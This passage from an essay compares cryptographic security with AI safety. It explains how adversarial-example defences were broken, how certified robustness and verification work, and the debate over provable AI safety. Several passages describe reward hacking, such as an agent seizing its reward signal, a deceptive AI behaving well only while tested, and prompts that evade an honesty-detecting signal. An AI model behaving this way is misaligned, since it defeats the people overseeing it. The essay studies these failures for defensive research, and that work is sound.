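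In both the 1998 example and the 2025 attack, the adversary gives the system a program that contains the system's own hash function. This is impossible with a random oracle, which has no short description to put in a program. Full Domain Hash and similar signature schemes never run an adversary's programs, so Koblitz and Menezes's defence still seems right for them. Their defence is much weaker for systems that are meant to prove statements about arbitrary programs.

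### 3SUM and shortest paths

HAWK's assumptions were easy to doubt because they were new. In October 2026, however, two old, simple and widely shared assumptions failed. Both belong to fine-grained complexity theory, which studies exactly how fast computers can solve fairly easy problems.

The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map with n places. *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (Abboud, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) states the corresponding hypothesis that this requires about n³ steps. Theorists used reductions from these two problems to argue that many others have no faster solution either.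 In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still described the 3SUM hypothesis as central to the field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

Eight months later, one of that paper's co-authors helped to refute it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995.

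Both hypotheses are false, but the improvement is too small to matter in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², even ignoring the new algorithm's extra overhead. Halving the number of steps would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Theorists usually call a problem hard if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. As far as anyone knows, recovering a HAWK key is still hard in this sense, because the new attack takes exponential time. But the attack reduced the security of HAWK-512 by 42 bits, and its designers gave it up. An engineer can't choose a key size just from knowing whether an asymptotic assumption is true.

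The refutation had much larger consequences for theory because many results depended on the two hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also used reductions to solve problems, whereas theorists had mostly used them to argue that problems were hard. Claude's algorithm quickly finds triangles in certain networks, and known reductions turned it into fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Further reductions refuted several related hypotheses at the same time. On 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. They extended the idea to finding k numbers that add up to zero, which refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd k.

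## Heuristic and certified defences for machine-learning models, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, machine-learning researchers have gone through much the same cycle as cipher designers. They proposed defences, broke each other's, and began looking for proofs that a defence works. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers can define a break of a classifier fairly precisely, as a small change to a picture that makes the classifier assign the wrong category.

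### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. An altered picture often looks identical to the original. Two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, described the problem in 2013.

A simple classifier shows how tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Randomly raising or lowering every number by 0.03 typically shifts the total by less than 0.02, because the changes mostly cancel out. An adversary who knows the weights can make every change lower the total, for a combined drop of 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. The classifier could therefore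 pass millions of random tests on a picture and still be easy for an adversary to fool.

Real neural networks are more complicated, but they behave somewhat like this over short distances. The attacker calculates the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes with each input number, then moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the error. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times while keeping the total change within a limit. The limit usually applies to either the largest change in any one number or the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

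Researchers usually assume that the adversary has the network and all its weights. This goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle, because a classifier has no secret key. The only secrets are the random choices that some defences make while they run, which the adversary can't predict.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers on defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They excluded two defences with provable claims and one that assumed the adversary could not see the network. One of the nine papers proposed a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a defence as such.

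Seven of the nine defences depended on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each input number with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.661 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell how to change the input. But the adversarial examples still exist. To find them, Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards, then calculated the gradient as if each sudden step from 0 to 1 were a gentle ramp. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack.

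They used the same technique against several other defences. When a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many alterations. The designers of one such defence had considered a stronger attack of this kind and dismissed it as computationally impossible.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as published | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
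| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning up the picture (best of several methods) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

In all, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and they published before the conference had taken place.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. The better one still classified 47% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Its designers' claims therefore held, but they were modest. Cryptographers would consider a network broken if it misclassified more than half of its inputs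 under attack.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, with 30% accuracy under attack. The network had trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one. Merkle and Hellman had similarly gained little security by repeating a weak disguise in their knapsack cryptosystem.

This sample is better than most collections of broken ciphers because the conference had fixed the list of papers. But it covers only one year, and reviewers may have favoured novel ideas over reliable ones.

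### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no one tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third of papers did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They wanted to know whether this change had made the newer defences more reliable.

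Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing ones that illustrated different ideas and leaving out those that seemed likely to fail for the same reason. They reported on all thirteen, whatever the outcome. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its designers had claimed. They contacted the designers, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

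One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at a single point is misleading. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr's team averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered versions of each picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

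Another defence looked for adversarial examples by adding noise to a picture and measuring how much the network's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of them. It worked because standard attacks produce pictures that the network classifies either with unusually high confidence or by a narrow margin. The new attack altered each picture until its scores matched those of an unaltered picture from another category, and the detector caught none. A third defence used so much randomness that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered pictures, so an adversary could resubmit a picture until the answer was wrong.

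Tramèr's team needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. They concluded that the designers already had the necessary tools but had mostly reused attacks built for earlier defences. They also found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. A designer who runs only a standard set of attacks is like someone testing a cipher in 1985 without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, except that the designer could usually have worked out the missing attack in a few weeks.

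The researchers chose the thirteen defences for variety, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not a general failure rate. They also did not try to show that the underlying ideas were worthless. But together, the two studies make a published test by a defence's own designers look like very weak evidence that the defence works.

Defenders of classifiers also lack a cipher designer's main advantage. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of a brute-force search but adds almost no work for the user. No comparable adjustment is known for neural networks. Athalye's team advised against counting the attacker's computing time when attacks take only seconds, because raising the time needed to fool a network from one second to ten does not make it more robust.

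### Randomised smoothing

Some researchers responded by looking for classifiers with a certificate, a guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the answer for a given picture. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of its kind for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

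The method turns any classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every number, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then can't change if the adversary alters the picture by a Euclidean length of less than

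R = (σ/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB)).

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Suppose there are only two categories, cat and dog, and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat". When the adversary moves the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case for the defender, the 10% of copies classified as "dog" all lie beyond a flat boundary on the side the adversary is moving towards. Because the noise is normally distributed, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture. If the adversary moves the picture by 0.5, the boundary is still 0.14 away, and 61% of the copies are classified as "cat". The majority changes only when the picture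 reaches the boundary. Any other arrangement of the "dog" region leaves at least as many copies classified as "cat".

The proof assumes nothing about the network or the adversary's computing power. Like Shannon's theorem for the one-time pad, and unlike a reduction, it doesn't depend on any problem being hard. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. Earlier proofs had given smaller radii for the same classifiers, much as the first proof for Full Domain Hash gave a weaker guarantee than Coron's.

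In practice nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from a sample and accepts a small chance of error. The sample size limits the radius that can be certified. If 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", the user can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Certifying twice that radius would take about 17 million copies, even if every one were classified as "cat".

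### What the certificate covers and what it costs

Cohen's team tested smoothing on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at the stated radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
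| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The ordinary ImageNet network that Athalye's team used was right about 78% of the time. Larger radii require more noise, which hides details the classifier needs. Smoothing also makes each answer slower, because the network must classify many copies of the picture.

The certified changes are very small. Within a radius of 1.0, an adversary can change a single number by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 numbers by 8 levels each. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, and an adversary who changes them all equally can change each by only about two-thirds of a level. People can hardly see a change of 8 levels to every number, but it has a Euclidean length of about 12, which is more than any certificate in the table covers.

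They also don't cover rotating the picture, changing the lighting or putting a sticker on the object, unless the pixel values change only slightly. A person can still recognise a stop sign after any of these changes. The definition uses Euclidean length because it makes proofs easier, but it matches human judgement only for very small changes.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If the classifier labels nearly all the noisy copies of a wolf photograph "dog", the theorem guarantees that small changes to the photograph won't correct the mistake. Researchers know the right answers on a test set, so they can leave wrong answers out of their count. Someone using the classifier on a new photograph knows that the answer is stable but not whether it is right.

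### Networks built to be certified

A different approach is to limit how quickly the network's output can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than that distance. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier with two categories answers "cat" when its score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.8. A change to the picture smaller than 0.8 cannot bring the score down to zero, so the answer stays "cat" within that radius. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error.

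The designer has to keep every layer 1-Lipschitz without making the network useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this with layers that rotate or shift the data without stretching it. Earlier networks of this type had mostly stopped improving at tens of millions of parameters, whereas LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion.

On ImageNet, their largest network certified 41.2% of pictures at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and correctly classified 57.0% of unaltered pictures. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%, against 14.2% for the earlier network of this type in their comparison. These are the best results so far for certificates that don't involve chance. On CIFAR-10, a much easier test with ten categories, the method certified 81.7% at the smaller radius after they added artificial pictures to the training data.

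In 2019, smoothing certified only 37% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version that replaces much of the sampling with a direct calculation. This version certifies more pictures than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times faster.

### Formal verification of neural networks

Smoothing and 1-Lipschitz designs change the classifier. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a given network has a certain property for every input in a specified set, for example that it answers "cat" for every picture within a certain distance of a particular cat picture. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this problem is NP-complete for the most common type of network. Exact methods can therefore take exponential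 time.

Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the output, but the range may be much too wide. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. The output is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only the range of each value finds that both intermediate results lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. The error grows with every layer. Better programs also track how values depend on the inputs. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into cases and try again, which can take exponential time.

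Since 2020 researchers have compared these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the 2026 contest. The largest network in the 2026 tests had 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that network allowed the adversary to change only a single pixel. One set of tests asked whether vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, could withstand small changes to every number in a picture. Their proposers had shrunk those networks to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Other tests included larger networks with transformer parts but let only four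 or five input numbers vary.

Network size alone is a poor measure of progress, since a narrow property of a large network can be easier to prove than a broad property of a small one. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or produce ranges too wide to be useful. Its conclusion that today's language models can't be verified still holds in 2026.

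Verification is difficult even for networks trained to make it easier. One set of six such networks came with 60,000 robustness questions, and a competition-winning program failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the program certified about 60% of the pictures and ran out of time on another 14%. The share of pictures on which the network resists every attack of the stated size is therefore between about 60% and 75%.

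In the same set, the networks built to withstand changes of 8 levels had certified accuracies of about 35%. Adversarial training had scored 47% against changes of about the same size in 2018. The 47% was measured under the best attack anyone tried, so a better attack could lower it, whereas the certified figure can't fall unless the verification program has a bug.

Such bugs are common enough to matter. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the program that came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded no incorrect answers from the runner-up, which AI had written over two months under the direction of two people. The organisers can catch a false claim of safety only when someone finds an input that refutes it, so a few of the test problems contain deliberately hidden failures. They hope eventually to require programs to output proofs that a separate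 checker can confirm.

A verified network can also differ from the one people run, as Lindell's version of Bluetooth differed from the real one. Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so the network people run can classify an input very close to a decision boundary differently from the verified one. A malicious compiler could alter the network after verification.

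One task in the competition, recognising when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, shows how the definition can fall short. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. For each question, the researchers generated variations, found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all, and asked for a proof that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Most of those points probably don't correspond to any sentence, and the proof doesn't cover a new phrasing of the question that falls outside the box.

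### Safety fine-tuning and patching

Developers of language models use safety fine-tuning, which is extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests. Many published defences for language models, including ones based on such training, have failed under adaptive attack.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety fine-tuning to patching in cybersecurity. Developers learn of an attack and train the model to resist it, but many similar attacks still work. New attacks take much less effort to develop than new defences, so attackers keep winning. The paper also compares safety fine-tuning to the Internet's routing system, whose designers did not plan for dishonest participants and which has been hard to secure since.

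The group's preferred model is the memory-safe programming language. Programs in older languages such as C often write data outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers can use these errors to take over a computer. Decades of patches and defences have not ended the problem, but languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent such errors. The group wants AI developers to look for similar design changes, and favours proposals for AI systems with mathematical guarantees.

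The record of defences for image classifiers supports much of this. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* cites an estimate of some 9,000 papers on the subject, none of which produced a satisfactory lasting defence. But adversarial training, which did best in 2018, is the defence most like patching, because developers find inputs that fool the network and train it to handle them. It worked better than the others because developers generated new attacks against the current network throughout training. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding failed because the developers trained against a weak attack. This suggests that the strength and variety of the attacks used in training matter more than whether the method counts as patching.

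Fine-tuning also differs from a software patch, in ways both better and worse. A programmer who adds a missing check to one line of code can be sure that the line is now safe, but has fixed nothing else. Fine-tuning adjusts a vast number of parameters at once. It may make the model resist attacks that were not included in the training, but it can't guarantee that even the original attack has stopped working, and it may change behaviour that was previously fine.

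The comparison with memory-safe languages is the weakest part of the argument. Those languages work because "never write outside the allotted space" is a precise rule that a computer can check. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a 1-Lipschitz network, which is robust by design, but only to small changes in the input numbers, and loses considerable accuracy. For language models, nobody has a comparable rule for what counts as harmful. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems people most want would have to refer to things like human intentions, which are hard to formalise.

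They also argue that formal methods are essential wherever failure would be catastrophic, but their main example doesn't show this. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced the error rate to about 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four errors in the whole program, compared with 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines in ordinary software. This is strong evidence that slow, expensive engineering works, but they don't claim that NASA achieved it by proving the program correct.

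The short essay *A perspective on AI safety* suggests a compromise closer to what cryptographers do. Researchers would state regularities observed in large models as explicit assumptions and derive defences that must work if the assumptions hold. When an attack succeeded, they could check whether the defence or the assumption was at fault. This would be an improvement on defences with no stated reason to work. But the assumptions would be far newer than the assumption that factoring is hard, and each new model could make them false.

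## The dispute over demanding proofs of AI safety, 2016 to 2026

Researchers can say fairly precisely what it means to fool an image classifier, but it is much harder to list everything a highly capable AI system might do wrong. Some researchers, citing cryptography, nevertheless want developers to prove such a system is safe before they run it. Others also cite cryptography but think nobody could meet that demand, and that pursuing it would draw effort away from methods that help now.

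### The security mindset

By about 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was comparing AI safety with computer security. He thought that designers of very capable AI, like cryptographers, would have to find a design that defeats every possible attack, which is harder to find and to confirm than a design for a bridge that stands up. A well-designed AI would not be hostile, but when it searched for ways to reach its goal, it might find some that its designers had overlooked.

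The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art, because finding a pattern in data makes the data easier to compress. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could get far more reward by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random, so the AI can't compress it without the key. Once the AI has the key, it can compress the string to almost nothing and collect a huge reward without learning anything about the world.

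Yudkowsky also admired cryptographers' preference for designs simple enough to reason about mathematically. His example of the danger of complexity was the German Enigma machine. In 1926 its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the rotors a second time. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could encrypt to itself. A codebreaker who suspected that a message contained a certain word could rule out every position where a letter of the word lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext.

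He therefore wanted AI safety researchers to formalise their ideas where they could, partly because formal proposals are easier to refute. Marcus Hutter, for example, had defined AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that such an agent would do best by seizing control of the signal from its programmers. Because the definition was exact, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else.

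This is much weaker than requiring a proof that an AI is safe. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) had already cited Koblitz and Menezes and concluded that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because the specification might be incomplete and the proof might contain an error. MIRI still held that a design with a proof might work and that one without a proof "definitely won't work". The second claim would be false in cryptography, where AES has no security proof and has lasted for 25 years.

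### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, asked for much more. They argued that mathematical proof is the only way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can be sure of controlling. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, neural networks discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI then rewrites these as ordinary programs. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, which people choose with AI's help. A small, trusted program checks the proof. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one existing checker is only about 300 lines long, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the finished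 programs would generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models are "far too messy" to verify easily.

They took cryptography as their model for describing adversaries precisely, and wanted to extend its methods to physical hardware such as locks and sensors.

Their argument that only proof is enough starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may well find that way.

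Cryptography provides a counterexample to the last step. The claim that no adversary can ever read an AES message without being told the key is false, and so has no proof, because an adversary might guess the key. But a guess succeeds with probability 2^−128, and nobody knows a much better method. Everyday security depends on such violations being too hard to find, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on how long the search takes.

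The plan depends on such violations staying hidden. Its hardware would check digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even a superintelligent AI can't do "what's provably impossible", but nobody has proved that forging a public-key signature is impossible. The security of these tools rests on hardness assumptions, which have been tested least against a superintelligent adversary. AI has already undermined the assumptions behind HAWK.

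Part of their forecast has held up well. They thought AI was close to a breakthrough in proving theorems. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to match people with PhDs at this within about two years, and it has. Goldhaber and Omohundro also sketched a hopeful scenario that hasn't happened, in which a model released in 2025 would rewrite the world's software with proofs and the software's vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear".

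### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and allows for quantities with unknown probabilities. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

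Suppose an AI controls a water tank that overflows above 10 metres. Each minute it drains half the water, and rain then adds some more. The world model says that the rain adds between 0 and 4 metres a minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level starts at 8 metres or less, then a minute later it is at most

8/2 + 4 = 8 metres.

The same reasoning applies to the next minute and every one after it, so one line of arithmetic covers every possible sequence of rainfall, which no amount of testing could do. But if a storm adds 7 metres in a minute, the level can reach 11 metres and overflow the tank. The theorem is still true, just as Krawczyk's theorem about TLS stayed true while attackers were reading passwords.

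As Omohundro describes the full scheme, a "gatekeeper" checks the proof and lets the AI's plan affect the world only if the proof is valid. Dalrymple and his colleagues argued that testing isn't enough because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. They were less absolute than Tegmark and Omohundro, and accepted that there might be other ways to get comparable guarantees.

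Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up to put these ideas into practice. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since scaled back its plans to control AI and expanded its plans to verify other things. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons. AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme cancelled a machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. International agreement on gatekeepers became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the applications work has shifted mainly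 towards cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because proofs have worked there. In an earlier US military programme, skilled attackers tried persistently to break systems built around seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. They failed to break the verified parts, even in a helicopter that carries a crew. The obstacle was the human effort such proofs took, which AI can now greatly reduce.

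Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will have to focus on checking specifications and assumptions. She also lists as an open question whether current alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable. The answer affects how much help the programme can get from AI, so its effort to make AI safe by proof now relies partly on other people aligning AI by other methods.

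### Security by steady improvement

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for "pragmatic AI safety." They pointed out that the people who protect military and commercial information face determined adversaries every day, yet try to improve security step by step rather than look for solutions that make failure impossible. They also noted that a superintelligence might break even RSA if it found a fast way to factor large numbers.

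A reader replied that cryptographers had often made progress by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions, and that this had greatly improved computer security. The person who answered this comment conceded the point for encryption, but argued that security involves far more than encryption (someone still has to keep the private keys private) and that theory has achieved much less for deep learning than for cryptography.

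The history of RSA padding supports the case for proofs. OAEP, designed to meet a general definition of security, resisted Bleichenbacher's attack, while repeated patches to the old padding did not reliably stop it. But Hendrycks and Woodside object to making guarantees the goal of the whole field, and one good padding scheme doesn't answer that objection. Their comparison with computer security has a different weakness. Security teams can improve step by step because they usually survive a breach and learn from it, whereas the people who want proofs of AI safety fear a failure that would leave no second chance.

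### Dickson's limits and Omohundro's reply

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term, mainly because a proof is about symbols and not about the world. Engineers used formal methods to check computer systems on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. These checks guaranteed something about the design of those systems, but not that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software.

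Dickson thought the threats people worry about most are also the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence might do to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate initial measurements, and Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

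He also doubted that outsiders could easily verify a proof about a physical machine. They could confirm each logical step, but they would still have to check that the machine in front of them was the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the Internet has no way to do this.

Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusion. He said that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make a circuit behave digitally even though the underlying physics is complicated. A proof also only has to put limits on what can happen, as the water-tank calculation does, so it doesn't require a full simulation.

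This is a good reply for chips and locks, but a weaker one for DNA. An engineer could probably verify that a machine rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers. An adversary would then look for a harmful sequence that isn't on the list, and a specification that ruled those out would require the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing.

Even chips have failed to behave as their designers intended. Omohundro himself brings up Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about the software would not have covered this, because it would have depended on memory keeping its contents. Omohundro concludes that designers should extend the proofs down to the physics of the chip. Koblitz and Menezes drew nearly the opposite conclusion from side channels,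 which they thought were hopeless to model formally.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's suggested projects include a simple test of the idea, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. Goldhaber took the bet. He later put his chance of winning below 10%, because six months had passed without anyone starting a relevant project. Failure for lack of trying is little evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it does suggest that physical guarantees are much further off than verified software.

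Hatfield-Dodds had also turned down an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. He supported the research but thought the paper too dismissive of other approaches, and he asked how a specification for a biology laboratory could prevent disasters without blocking legitimate research. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he favoured using AI to write verified software but said this was no substitute for working on AI safety.

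### The missing definition

Some of the people best placed to prove theorems about AI say they don't know what the theorem should be. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define security for encryption and signatures, was at first interested in applying cryptography to alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she recalls looking up the term and finding that it meant agreement with human values, which "seem to be a moving target". Her talk *What Cryptography Can Tell Us about AI*, advertised in MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), concentrated on goals that are easier to define, such as keeping training data private and verifying a model's quality.

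When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2022, his colleagues hoped that theorems about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover would help people get the truth out of a superintelligent AI. Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that those theorems all need a mathematical statement to verify, and that turning "this AI will be nice" into one may be 90% of the problem. He still sees a need for theory, because he fears that methods with only experimental support will stop working when it matters most, and he is recruiting students to look for something better.

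The cryptographer Wei Dai, who in 2002 found the weakness in SSH that the BEAST attack later exploited in TLS, gave an example of how hard the definitions could be. In his example, the specification requires AI to respect people's property, and someone builds a fortress that no AI can enter. An AI then uses a convincing but mistaken philosophical argument to persuade the owner to replace their goals with its own. Dai asked whether the owner's property was still secure, and how anyone could define "subverted" without first defining a person's real goals.

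Cryptographers once lacked definitions too, and took twelve years to get from Rabin's theorem to a definition that covers chosen-ciphertext attacks. So the lack of a definition of alignment today doesn't show that none is possible. But secrecy and forgery concern strings of bits and who can compute them, whereas alignment concerns what people want and what happens to them. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that even adversarial examples lack a fully satisfactory definition.

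Researchers in both cryptography and AI safety are working on the gap. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa and Durak, 2026) starts from cryptography's existing methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists specifying a system's purpose and verifying that the system meets it as separate research tasks. AI has recently become very good at verification, which makes specification more urgent. A proof that an AI meets the wrong specification could do harm if people stop monitoring the AI because of it.

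### Assumptions that red teams can attack

*A perspective on AI safety* proposes deriving defences from explicit assumptions about large models, which avoids the choice between proofs and experiments. It suggests starting from scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with size and training, and representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Red teams would then attack the assumptions directly, and researchers would gradually replace them with more basic ones.

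The proposal allows assumptions about either the average case or the worst case. Suppose an internal signal reveals dishonesty on 999 prompts out of 1,000. Researchers can test this average-case assumption by trying more prompts. But an adversary who can run the model privately needs only about 1,000 attempts to find a prompt that evades the signal. A defence against this adversary needs the worst-case assumption that no such prompt exists, or at least that nobody can find one. Red teams can refute that assumption by finding such a prompt, but they cannot confirm it by failing to find one.

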